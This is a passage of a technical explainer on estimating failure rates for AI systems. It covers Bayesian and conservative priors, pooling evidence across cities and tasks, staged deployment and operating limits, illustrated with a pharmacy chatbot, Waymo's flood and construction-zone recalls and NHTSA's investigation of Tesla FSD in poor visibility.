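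| Failures per customer exceed the forecast, but failures per use match it | A few heavy users | Plot failures against use instead of time |
| The forecast holds in some hospitals or weeks and fails in others | Local conditions, or strata that are too coarse | Break the rates down by place, week and equipment |
| The field rate is far below the forecast | Unreported failures, or a test harder than real use | Plant known failures in the field records and count how many reviewers catch |
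| A new kind of failure appears in the field | A condition missing from the test | Search older records for it, then add it to the test |

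## Combining the evidence and extending the claim to a new environment

Once a developer understands why its laboratory forecast and field results differ, it usually wants to combine them into one estimate of the failure rate, which it can do with Bayesian inference. The developer first assigns a probability to each possible failure rate based on the laboratory tests. These probabilities form the prior. It then multiplies each one by the chance of the observed field data at that rate, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. This gives the posterior, which becomes the prior when more field data arrive.

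### Turning test results into a prior

A convenient prior for a failure rate is the gamma distribution, which works like an imaginary record of a failures in b units of exposure. After k real failures in n units of exposure, the average of the posterior is

(a + k) / (b + n)

The pharmacy chain forecast 0.65 errors per 10,000 conversations, with a relative standard error of 28%. A count of *a* errors has a relative standard error of 1/√*a*, so the forecast is as precise as a count of 1/0.28², or about 12.8, errors in 196,000 conversations. The field data contained 26 errors in 200,000 conversations, or 1.3 per 10,000. Combining the two gives 38.8 errors in 396,000 conversations, or 0.98 per 10,000, which is just below the chain's limit of 1.

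The chain shouldn't rely on that figure. Averaging two sources makes sense only if they estimate the same rate, and the chain already knows that its pilot understated the share of long conversations. With the shares from the field logs, the same laboratory results give a forecast of 1.13, or about 24 errors in 213,000 conversations, and the combined estimate rises to 1.21.

Even then, a test question may deserve less weight than a real one. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts from a test in which a program detected 2,334 of 2,440 cones. The raw counts leave almost no statistical uncertainty, so the method adds some by hand to allow for doubts about the dataset's quality. The pharmacy chain could do something similar by halving both numbers in its imaginary record. With the original forecast, this would move the combined estimate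 across the limit, from 0.98 to 1.09. If a claim holds only at one choice of discount, the chain needs more field data.

### Why the prior matters most when failures are few

Priors meant to express ignorance give different bounds when there are no failures. The uniform prior treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior gives extra weight to values near 0 and 1. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound is 3/n under the uniform prior and 1.9/n under the Jeffreys prior. After 100 failures, the two bounds differ by less than 1%.

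The choice of prior matters most for rare and severe failures. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out that an assessor who picks a complete distribution for convenience usually adds assumptions that nobody can justify. When the data contain few or no failures, these assumptions can determine the conclusion.

### Using the worst prior that fits

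Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor state a few beliefs that the evidence can support instead of a complete prior. Among all the priors consistent with those beliefs, it finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. Researchers first developed the method for systems such as nuclear protection software and considered only records without failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a version for driverless cars that allows for failures.

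In the main example, the assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car meets a design target of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the rate for human drivers in 2013. The assessor also believes that no car can do better than one death per million billion miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. The assessor has to prove only that the car is at least as safe as those human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

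The worst prior puts all its probability on two values. With 90% probability the car exactly meets the design target ε, and with 10% probability it is just barely worse than the human rate p. Among all the unacceptable cars, this one is the most likely to produce a clean record, so a clean record counts least against it. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is acceptable is

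0.9 · e^(−εn) / [0.9 · e^(−εn) + 0.1 · e^(−pn)]

After 69 million miles, the chance of no deaths is 99% for the good car and 47% for the bad one. The formula gives 0.893 / (0.893 + 0.047), or 95%.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the design target | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| Classical bound, no prior | 275 million |

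The classical and Bayesian figures aren't directly comparable, because only the Bayesian one is a probability that this car is acceptable, given the prior.

Most of the saving in test miles at 90% comes from the prior. The road test only raises the odds that the car is acceptable from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. An assessor who could justify only 50% beforehand would reach 68% after the same 69 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90% on simple backup systems that can stop the car without machine learning, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. They would start from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved free of safety faults. This is reasonable for a braking circuit, but there are few comparable systems for a car that has to recognise a flooded street.

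The method also can't support a claim stricter than the design target, however many miles the car drives, because the assessor has stated no belief about any lower failure rate.

After a single death, the total needed for 95% confidence by the same method rises from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, while the classical figure rises only from 275 million to 435 million. In the worst prior, the good car's death rate is now at the floor of one per million billion miles, so a death in such a car would be almost impossible. If the assessor raises the floor a thousandfold, the total falls to about 0.9 billion miles. The floor hardly affects the total when there have been no deaths, so an assessor may not think about it carefully until a death makes the result depend on it.

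The method is more practical for modest targets. If the pharmacy chain were 90% confident beforehand that its chatbot made at most 1 error in 100,000 conversations, it would need about 8,300 error-free conversations to claim an error rate of at most 1 in 10,000, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three.

### Cautious assumptions that give optimistic answers

The most conservative prior assumes that a car which misses its safety target is barely worse than a human driver, because a clean record is weak evidence against a slightly bad car. After 10 million miles without a death, this prior gives 91% confidence that the car is acceptable. Assuming that such a car is ten times as deadly as a human driver seems more cautious, but it gives 96% confidence, because a car that dangerous would probably have killed someone in that distance.

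The pessimistic assumption is still useful for a different quantity, the expected death rate, for which it gives nearly the highest possible value. Zhao and colleagues show that each quantity has its own worst prior, and that any error from using one quantity's worst prior to calculate another makes the result too optimistic.

Coarse data can cause the same problem. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. Suppose it makes 900 billion decisions without a failure and then fails once. An assessor who ignores the type of failure needs roughly 10 billion more failure-free decisions to restore the lost confidence, while one who takes the type into account needs about 10 trillion.

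The reason is that a good monitor might almost never make one of the two errors. If the failure was a missed danger, then under the worst prior a good monitor practically never misses one, so this monitor must be bad. Further successes can't restore confidence unless the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of error separately. Many assessors will find this result too harsh, but it is a reason to gather evidence about each error rate before launch. When the type of error is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible split of the failures between the two types and taking the lowest.

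They also tested the assumption that decisions are independent. When their assessor had any doubt about this assumption, a growing record without failures raised confidence at first but eventually lowered it. A very long run of successes may come from a long stretch of easy conditions, which provides little evidence about performance in hard ones.

### Carrying evidence to another city

Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A, and the company wants to use it in city B. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to two unknown death rates, one for each city. The assessor keeps the earlier beliefs about A and adds a level of confidence that the car's death rate in B is no higher than in A. The same mathematics applies to an old and a new version of the software.

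| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles in B without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the requirement. With 20 points of doubt, the company needs more miles in B than the 69 million it needed in A, which seems absurd. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor had a strong direct belief about A's death rate, but has only a weaker belief about B, that its death rate is no higher than A's. An assessor who has good direct evidence about B, such as tests on its streets, should use that too.

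A longer record in A at first reduces the number of clean miles needed in B. At 99% confidence, the formula requires no miles in B once A has about 93 million clean miles. But a company that launched on this basis would be relying on the 99% figure, and it should ask what evidence could distinguish 99% from 95%. If A's record becomes extremely long, the requirement for B starts to rise again, because the record then suggests that A is exceptionally safe and B could more easily be worse.

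People often justify applying past safety data to a new environment by calling that environment less stressful. This justification holds only if the system's own failure rate is no higher there. For self-driving cars, a low human crash rate in a new city is weak evidence of that, because Waymo's injury crash rates vary much less between cities than human drivers' rates do.

The formula for the overall rate shows what the assessor has to check. The system in the fog example fails once per million hours in clear air and 50 times in fog, which makes 1.49 overall when fog takes up 1% of its time. Suppose a new city has half as much fog but also has snow 0.5% of the time. The overall rate there is

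0.99 × 1 + 0.005 × 50 + 0.005 × (rate in snow)

The new city is less stressful only if the system fails fewer than 50 times per million hours in snow, and the assessor can't determine that from the system's record elsewhere. The failure rate in fog might also differ if the new city's fog is thicker. The assessor therefore needs to confirm that the old strata cover the new city's conditions, that the failure rate within each stratum is the same there, and that the dangerous strata don't make up a larger share of the new mix.

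### Borrowing strength from several places

Once a system has operated in several cities, an assessor can see how much its failure rate tends to vary between them. This is a better guide to the next city than a yes-or-no judgement about whether it is worse. Partial pooling uses this variation to move each city's estimate towards the group average, with the largest adjustments for cities with the least data.

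The weight follows from combining two estimates of the logarithm of a city's failure rate. The first is the group average. If the true logarithms vary between cities with variance τ², the group average is off by about that much for any one city. The second is the city's own record. With N failures, the logarithm of the observed rate has a variance of about 1/N. The best combination weights each estimate by 1 divided by its variance, so the weight on the city's own record is

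Z = N / (N + 1/τ²) = Nτ² / (Nτ² + 1)

Insurers call Z the credibility weight. With 10 failures and a between-city variance of 0.05 (cities typically differ by about 22%), Z is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33.

Suppose those 10 failures occurred in 10 million miles, a rate of 1 per million, while the group average is 0.5 per million. The logarithm of the city's rate is higher than that of the group average by ln 2, or 0.69. The city's data has a weight of one third, and a third of 0.69 is 0.23, so the pooled estimate is 0.5 × e^0.23, or 0.63 per million miles. With 20 failures the weight would be 0.5, and with 100 it would be 0.83.

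The formula breaks down for a city with no failures, because it gives Z = 0 and the city's estimate stays at the group average even after a hundred million miles. Modeling the city rates with a gamma distribution avoids this, because the weight then depends on how many failures the group average predicts for the city. If the group average predicts 10 failures and the city has none, the weight is again a third, and the estimate falls to two thirds of the group average.

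The between-city variance is hard to estimate. Even if an analyst knew the exact rates in four cities and estimated τ² as 0.05, its 95% interval would be about 0.016 to 0.7. For a city with 10 failures, the weight could then range from 0.14 to 0.87.

Partial pooling also assumes that we have no reason in advance to expect a particular city's failure rate to be higher or lower than the others'. If the city in the example has icy hills and its true rate is 1, the pooled estimate is 37% too low. A safety claim for a city should therefore report the upper bound from the city's own record alongside the pooled estimate.

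### What four Waymo cities show

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied partial pooling to 648 crashes of Waymo's driverless cars from June 2025 to April 2026 to help insurers set prices in cities where such cars have no history. The data include every crash that Waymo had to report to federal regulators, regardless of fault, so the rates are much higher than injury-crash rates.

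| City | Crashes | Estimated million miles | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights are low given the number of crashes. With a between-city variance of 0.05, the formula above would give Phoenix a weight of 0.87. Jang instead measured how much the rate within each city varied between software versions and quarters of the year, and found far more variation than chance would explain. As a result, a city needs about 56 million miles before its own rate gets half the weight.

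The mileage estimates are a weak point because Waymo doesn't publish miles for this exact period. Jang divided an estimated total of 116 million miles according to each city's share of all miles up to December 2025, which gives Austin 6% and Phoenix 40%. But Waymo's later totals imply that in the first half of 2026, Austin had about 11% of the four cities' miles and Phoenix 26%. If those shares applied to the whole period, the four crash rates would range from 4.5 to 7.0 instead of 2.9 to 10.2. The true range is probably in between, and much of the apparent difference between cities may come from the mileage estimates.

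Jang tested the method by leaving out each city in turn, predicting its crashes from the other three, and scoring the prediction by the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual count. Partial pooling scored −28 in total, and the alternative, which used one common rate for every city, scored −133 (higher is better). This alternative is complete pooling, although Jang calls it "no pooling". The result therefore shows that assuming the same crash rate in every city is a mistake. About three quarters of the gap comes from Phoenix, whose mileage is among the most doubtful.

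The predictions for new cities were 0.68 crashes per million miles in Miami, 0.98 in Denver and 1.18 in Boston. Their intervals are very wide, from 0.05 to 11 for Miami, and all three central predictions are far below the lowest rate Waymo's cars had in any of the four existing cities. The predictions are probably this low because the formula leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the version involved in about 99% of the crashes multiplies the rate by about 6. Including that factor raises the predictions to roughly 4, 6 and 7, in line with the existing cities.

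The omission would mislead an insurer that updates the prediction after launch. In Jang's example, three crashes in Boston's first million miles raise the estimate from 1.2 to 2.2 crashes per million miles, even though three is well below the four-city average of 5.6. A developer can catch such mistakes by checking whether the model reproduces the rates in cities where they are already known.

Jang also tried to make predictions for new cities rely more on data from similar ones. A program learned a similarity score from road maps, census data and records of human crashes. It rated Boston and San Francisco as 0.87 similar and Austin and Phoenix as 0.91. If a new city has a similarity of s to a single existing city, the model predicts that its deviation from the average will be s times that city's, and leaves 1 − s² of the variance unexplained. At 0.87, that is 24% of the variance, or about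 half the standard deviation, so the prediction is considerably uncertain even for a close match.

With four cities, the learned score predicted crashes no better than treating all cities as interchangeable. In simulations, the score needed about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of beating a simpler measure of similarity. Jang generated the simulated crash rates from the learned score itself, so the estimate of twelve assumes the score is right. If risks for driverless cars depend on things the maps and human crash records leave out, such as construction zones, no number of cities would be enough.

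### Pooling across tasks for language models

For a language model, different environments mean different kinds of task. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) groups related tasks into domains such as coding and reasoning. Results on one task inform the estimated success rates for others in the same domain, while the domains are treated as independent. The method then weights tasks by the operational profile, which is how often each is expected in deployment. It also calculates the chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure, which falls quickly as n grows. A system that succeeds on 99% of tasks has a 37% chance of completing 100 in a row.

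Assessors can enter ranges for their prior beliefs instead of single numbers. For example, they might believe that a model's success rate in reasoning is 80% to 90%, and give that belief the weight of 30 to 100 observations. Suppose the model then gets 12 of 20 tasks of a new kind right. In a simplified version of the calculation, the lowest estimate combines this result with 24 successes in 30 observations, which gives 72%, and the highest combines it with 90 in 100, which gives 85%. The whole range is above the observed 60%. Reporting a range shows how much the estimate depends on the prior, but the range is cautious only if it includes sufficiently pessimistic priors.

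The researchers found that the older model GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on one reading test and 55% on another, although both tests belonged to the reasoning domain. Pooling the two results would have given a poor first guess for either test. Domains can also be less independent than assumed, because a fault in the software that serves the model would affect both coding and reasoning.

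Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no records of real use, so they took the sizes of the test sets as the operational profile. They also limit the method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, so it doesn't cover agents that remember earlier work.

### How much evidence survives an update

After an update, a developer can keep all the old evidence only if the change can't affect failures. For machine learning this is hard to show, because retraining to fix one behaviour can alter others. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) addresses the usual situation, in which engineers think the replacement is better but can't be sure.

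Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted statistical growth models to 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's test cars. With corrections for past errors, the models were useful for planning tests, but the same group warns against using such trends to judge safety. The trend can fall even if some updates make things worse, and the model can't detect a bad update until failures occur. Takeovers may also become rarer because drivers trust the car more and stop watching for danger.

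Running both versions on the same cases gives more direct evidence. Suppose the pharmacy chain replays 10,000 recorded dosing questions and the two versions differ on 10 of them. Only the new version is correct on 8 of those, and only the old one on the other 2. If the chain started with no preference, it can now be about 97% confident that the new version makes no more errors on such questions than the old one. In the two-city calculation, 97% confidence would require about 49 million further miles, which is between the two cases in the table. The 97% doesn't cover anything the replay leaves out, such as longer conversations or a new tool.

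A simpler approach is to give old evidence less weight. If the old version made 26 errors in 200,000 conversations and the chain keeps a quarter of that record, the new version starts with 6.5 errors in 50,000. Two errors in the next 50,000 conversations then give a combined rate of 0.85 per 10,000. The same weight must apply to both errors and conversations. Suppose engineers fix the cause of 20 of the 26 errors. Deleting those 20 while keeping all 200,000 conversations would give a rate of 0.3 per 10,000, but this assumes that the fix is perfect and caused no new errors.

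Developers also need version records detailed enough to show when old evidence stops applying. In Jang's data, the federal crash reports distinguish only three versions of Waymo's software, and nearly all the crashes fall under one of them, so outsiders can't see the effect of most updates.

### Entering a new environment in stages

A system's first exposure to a new environment is the most dangerous because the developer knows least about the environment then. Researchers have formalised a solution called confidence bootstrapping, in which the developer starts with a small deployment and uses its failure-free record to justify a larger one. Salako and Muhammad describe it as a way to contain risk early while evidence accumulates.

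One way to set the size of each stage is to limit the harm it would do if the developer's pessimistic estimate were correct:

exposure in the next stage = tolerable number of failures / current upper bound

Suppose a robotaxi company starts with a gamma prior equivalent to observing one injury crash in 750,000 miles, about twice the rate of Waymo's fleet elsewhere. The 95% upper bound is then 4 per million miles. If the company tolerates one expected injury crash per stage at that bound, the first stage is 250,000 miles. The table shows the bound per million miles after each stage if there have been no injury crashes so far, or if the first one happens during that stage.

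| Stage | Bound at the start | Miles allowed | Bound after no crashes | Bound after one crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 250,000 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 330,000 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 440,000 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 590,000 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Each stage without a crash allows the next to be a third larger. A crash in stage 3 would shrink stage 4 from 590,000 miles to about 370,000. The company can decide how fast to grow without first settling whether the crash was bad luck, though it should still investigate the cause.

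Before the first stage, the company should compare the new city's operational profile with the old ones and test any new strata in simulation or on a closed track. It can then run its vehicles with a human ready to take over. A chatbot developer entering a new country could first run a deployment simulation on conversations recorded in the local language, then serve 1% of customers.

Companies usually begin with easy conditions, such as daytime driving in a few districts. This protects people, but if the company in the table drives only by day in all four stages, its 1.6 million miles don't lower the bound for night driving. When it adds night driving, it should start with a small, separate stage, even if its daytime fleet is already large.

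Some failures also depend on the size of the deployment. Twenty cars can't reveal a problem like Waymo's backlog at dark traffic signals, however many miles they drive. Before each expansion, the company should therefore simulate the load that the larger fleet would put on shared systems.

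## Setting limits on the conditions in which the system may operate

A company that starts with easy conditions in a new city needs a rule for what its cars do when the weather turns bad. Such a rule, called an operating limit, sets a threshold on some condition, such as visibility or conversation length, beyond which the system must slow down, hand over to a person or stop. A developer can derive the threshold from the system's degradation curve.

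### From a degradation curve to a limit

The pharmacy chain's chatbot made more dosing errors as conversations grew longer. The chain's target of 1 error per 10,000 conversations amounts to 10 errors per 10,000 dosing questions, because one conversation in ten contains such a question. Suppose the chain also sets a ceiling of 30 errors per 10,000 dosing questions at any conversation length, so that no customer faces an error rate more than three times the target average.

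The fitted curve reaches 30 after about 45 messages. But the curve is based on only 31 errors, so the chain should use the upper end of its 95% interval, which reaches 30 after about 38 messages. More test questions would narrow the interval, and the chain could then justify a looser limit.

The next step in the chain is to subtract a margin for measurement error and delay. Software can count messages exactly, so the margin here only has to cover delay. The chatbot shouldn't cut a customer off in the middle of a question. If finishing the topic and passing the customer to a pharmacist takes up to 8 messages, the chatbot has to start doing so after 30 messages.

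In the pilot, 5% of dosing questions came after about 50 or more messages. If pharmacists answer those, the chatbot's expected error rate falls from 6.5 to 3.3 per 10,000 questions. Some customers will open a new conversation instead, which resets the count. The chatbot then no longer has the information that the patient is a child, so the limit may cause the kind of error it was meant to prevent.

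### How fast a car may drive in fog

A car must be able to stop within the distance at which it can reliably detect an obstacle. At speed v, it covers vt metres during the delay t before the brakes act. Braking at a constant rate a takes another v²/2a metres. The highest safe speed is the one at which the two add up to the detection distance d:

vt + v²/(2a) = d, so v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

With a delay of one second, braking at 6 m/s² and a detection distance of 60 metres, the car can stop in time at speeds up to −6 + √756, or about 21.5 m/s (77 km/h). At that speed, it travels 21.5 metres before it brakes and 38.5 metres while braking.

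The formula comes from physics, but the 60 metres has to come from a degradation curve. It should be a cautious estimate of the distance at which the car still detects nearly every obstacle in fog of that density, which may differ from how far a person can see. The car may also detect an object before identifying it. If the car can only tell a stopped lorry from an overhead sign within 40 metres, the highest safe speed is 16.7 m/s.

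The margins below are invented, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added assumption | Distance the car can rely on | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 m | 21.5 m/s (77 km/h) |
| True distance may be 20% below the car's estimate | 48 m | 18.7 m/s (67 km/h) |
| Fog may cut another 10 m before the car notices | 38 m | 16.2 m/s (58 km/h) |
| Wet road, braking at only 4 m/s² | 38 m | 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) |

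Even the last row assumes an obstacle that stands still. A vehicle coming the other way would use up the distance faster.

### Slowing down, handing over or stopping

Slowing down is the natural response to fog because it shortens the stopping distance. Handing control to the driver is much harder to do safely. Suppose the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and start braking. At 21.5 m/s the car covers 107 metres in that time, far more than the 60 metres of visibility. With t = 5, the formula allows only 10.2 m/s (37 km/h), so a car designed to hand over in fog has to slow down first.

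Stopping requires a safe place to stop, since a stationary car on a foggy motorway is itself an obstacle. The system may also be unsure whether it needs to stop. Let p be the probability that a flooded road is impassable, H the harm from driving into impassable water and S the harm from stopping for no reason. Stopping is the better choice when

pH > (1 − p)S, or p > S/(S + H)

If driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop once the probability of deep water passes 2%.

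### Separate thresholds for entry and exit

A system with a single threshold switches back and forth between modes when conditions are close to that threshold. Suppose the visibility stays exactly at a threshold of 60 metres, and the car's readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5 metres. Half the readings fall below 60, so a car that takes one independent reading per second would change mode about every two seconds.

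The usual remedy is to start the restriction when a reading falls below 60 metres and end it only when a reading rises above 80. With the same scatter, a reading above 80 would occur by chance only about once in nine hours. The developer can also require the better visibility to last several minutes before the restriction ends. The safety margins belong in the 60-metre threshold, because the car drives without restriction until a reading falls below it.

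### The cost of stopping too often

Suppose a car spends 1% of its operating hours in fog. Its detector recognises fog in 95% of those hours and wrongly reports it in 2% of clear hours. The car then spends 2.9% of its time under restriction, and two thirds of that time is unnecessary. People who get many false warnings tend to ignore the real ones.

Stopped cars also get in other people's way. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that cars unable to get through flooded streets caused traffic jams. In April 2026, at least a hundred of Baidu's self-driving taxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

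A pause can increase injuries if passengers switch to a more dangerous way of travelling. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as its cars. If every passenger switched to a car with a human driver, a pause would prevent injuries only in conditions that multiply the Waymo cars' injury crash rate by a factor more than 5.6 times as large as the factor for human drivers. Deep water may well be such a condition, but ordinary rain probably isn't. This is only a rough guide, because some passengers would stay at home and the 5.6 figure depends on a disputed benchmark.

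### Why recognising bad conditions can fail

An operating limit has no effect if the system doesn't detect that it has crossed the limit. Recognising fog, like recognising pedestrians, has a failure rate that depends on the environment, and the misses may be concentrated in the most dangerous conditions.

The system in the earlier fog example fails 50 times per million hours in fog. Suppose nine tenths of those hours are in light fog, where it fails 10 times per million hours, and the rest are in dense fog, where it fails 410 times per million hours. Suppose also that the detector recognises the fog in 90% of foggy hours, and that the operating limit cuts the rate in those hours to 2 failures per million.

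| Foggy hours that the detector misses | Failures per million hours in fog |
|---|---|
| A random tenth | 6.8 |
| All the dense fog | 42.8 |
| Every hour, as if there were no limit | 50 |

A detector with 90% sensitivity can therefore remove most of the risk or hardly any of it, so the developer has to measure sensitivity separately at each severity. It should also count each spell of fog once, because thousands of camera frames from one morning aren't independent. By the rule of three, the developer needs to test the detector on 300 dense spells without a miss to claim that it misses fewer than 1% of such spells.

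The detector often depends on the same sensors that the bad conditions impair. Waymo's cars use lasers among other sensors, and heavy rain can scatter the light. Cars also lack instruments for measuring the depth of a puddle, as the Georgia Tech researcher Glen Chou explains in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026). So a storm that floods a road can also make the flood harder to judge. An independent source such as a weather service avoids this problem, but its alerts may come too late or cover too large an area.

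### Tesla's warnings in fog and glare

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras and requires the driver to watch the road. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view was poor. In October 2024 the road safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation into whether this software recognises poor visibility and warns drivers in time.

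NHTSA closed the first phase in March 2026 with a summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its vision, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This resembles the bad case in the table above, in which the detector misses the conditions where detection matters most.

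Tesla started work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them. Nine crashes are also too few for a precise estimate, since the 95% interval for three in nine runs from 7% to 70%.

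The nine crashes don't give a failure rate either. Tesla said limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The distance the cars drove in fog or glare is also unknown. NHTSA has since asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by visibility, so even a full answer wouldn't provide that distance.

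Tesla's position is that FSD requires an attentive driver at all times, as NHTSA noted in a message to the company. On that view, the driver is the main safeguard in fog. Tesla has also said that "direct photon counting", a new way of processing the camera signal, eliminates the degradation from glare. In March 2026, NHTSA didn't know which cars had it.

Some of Tesla's public statements are hard to reconcile with the demand that drivers pay constant attention. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, lists a post by Tesla saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, saying that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these posts has less reason to prepare for a handover. The agency also asks why Tesla changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A milder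 alert may make false alarms less annoying, but it may also lead drivers to overlook real warnings.

The investigation is now an engineering analysis, a more detailed phase that covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for a question about reducing false detections to 23 September. The case was still at this stage in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

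Tesla has meanwhile begun to release a new version of FSD, claiming a 25-fold improvement in how often drivers must intervene in safety-critical situations. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* points out that Tesla hasn't explained the comparison. The new version also monitors drivers' attention less strictly in its faster driving profiles. Even if the average improvement is real, it wouldn't show that the software recognises fog in time.

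### What a limit has to specify

The July letter is a good checklist for any operating limit, because NHTSA asks for performance and timing condition by condition.

| What the agency asks Tesla for | What it contributes to a limit |
|---|---|
| Greatest distances for detecting and classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | The degradation curve |
| Measures of severity, such as visibility range or fog density | The scale on which to set the threshold |
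| Time from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it, and from then until it alerts the driver | The margin for detection delay |
| Time from the alert until the system disengages | The time a driver has to take over |
| Braking or steering at or before disengagement | The response |
| Conditions that the system can't recognise | The cases in which the limit won't work |
| Correct detections, false alarms and misses, with the cutoff used | The detector's own failure rate |
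| Trade-offs from changes meant to reduce false braking | The cost of stopping too often |

For the car in the fog example, the distance would be 60 metres and the delay one second. The letter has no direct question about when a driver may switch the system back on after it disengages, but a complete limit needs a threshold for that too.

### Waymo's flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept it into a creek, as AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports. Slowing down was the wrong response because, although it helps in fog, it does not keep a car out of deep water.

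Waymo tightened its operating limits the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles. Waymo owns them all, so it could apply the new limits itself without taking the fleet off the road. When it filed the recall in May, it was still developing a permanent fix.

The tighter limits didn't prevent a sudden downpour in Atlanta from trapping another empty car on 20 May. Waymo said the car was trapped before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before the company's own triggers could take effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. A limit based on such alerts needs to allow for the delay between the first heavy rain and the alert, which may mean restricting the cars whenever a storm is possible.

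Waymo has begun to pause service based on forecasts. It paused service in six southern cities in May, partly because more rain was forecast. In November, a few days after its cars stalled on flooded streets in San Francisco, it announced that it would stop rides across the Bay Area ahead of storms forecast for Thanksgiving week, as ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports. Acting on a forecast largely removes the detection delay, but it also leaves passengers without the service on days when most streets turn out to be passable.

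### Closed freeway lanes and a good average record

Roadworks caused a separate series of failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the zones or had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. A car can therefore break an operating limit it has detected unless the developer specifies which rules take priority.

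Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and began updating their software on 16 June. It started returning to freeways on 25 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in all its markets and issued a new recall, which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on the fix in late November.

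There were 13 events in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but judging whether the June update helped also requires the number of closures the cars encountered. Waymo also expanded its service in California in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026).

The June return shows why an exit threshold needs its own evidence. The recall report describes what the new software does but gives no failure rate before or after the update. Waymo could, for example, have required the software to handle 3,000 varied closures in simulation and on test tracks without entering one, which would support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate under those conditions. California now wants proof that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it reconsiders the ban, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from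 freeways after construction zone incidents*.

NHTSA is also examining whether an update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses, and most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports.

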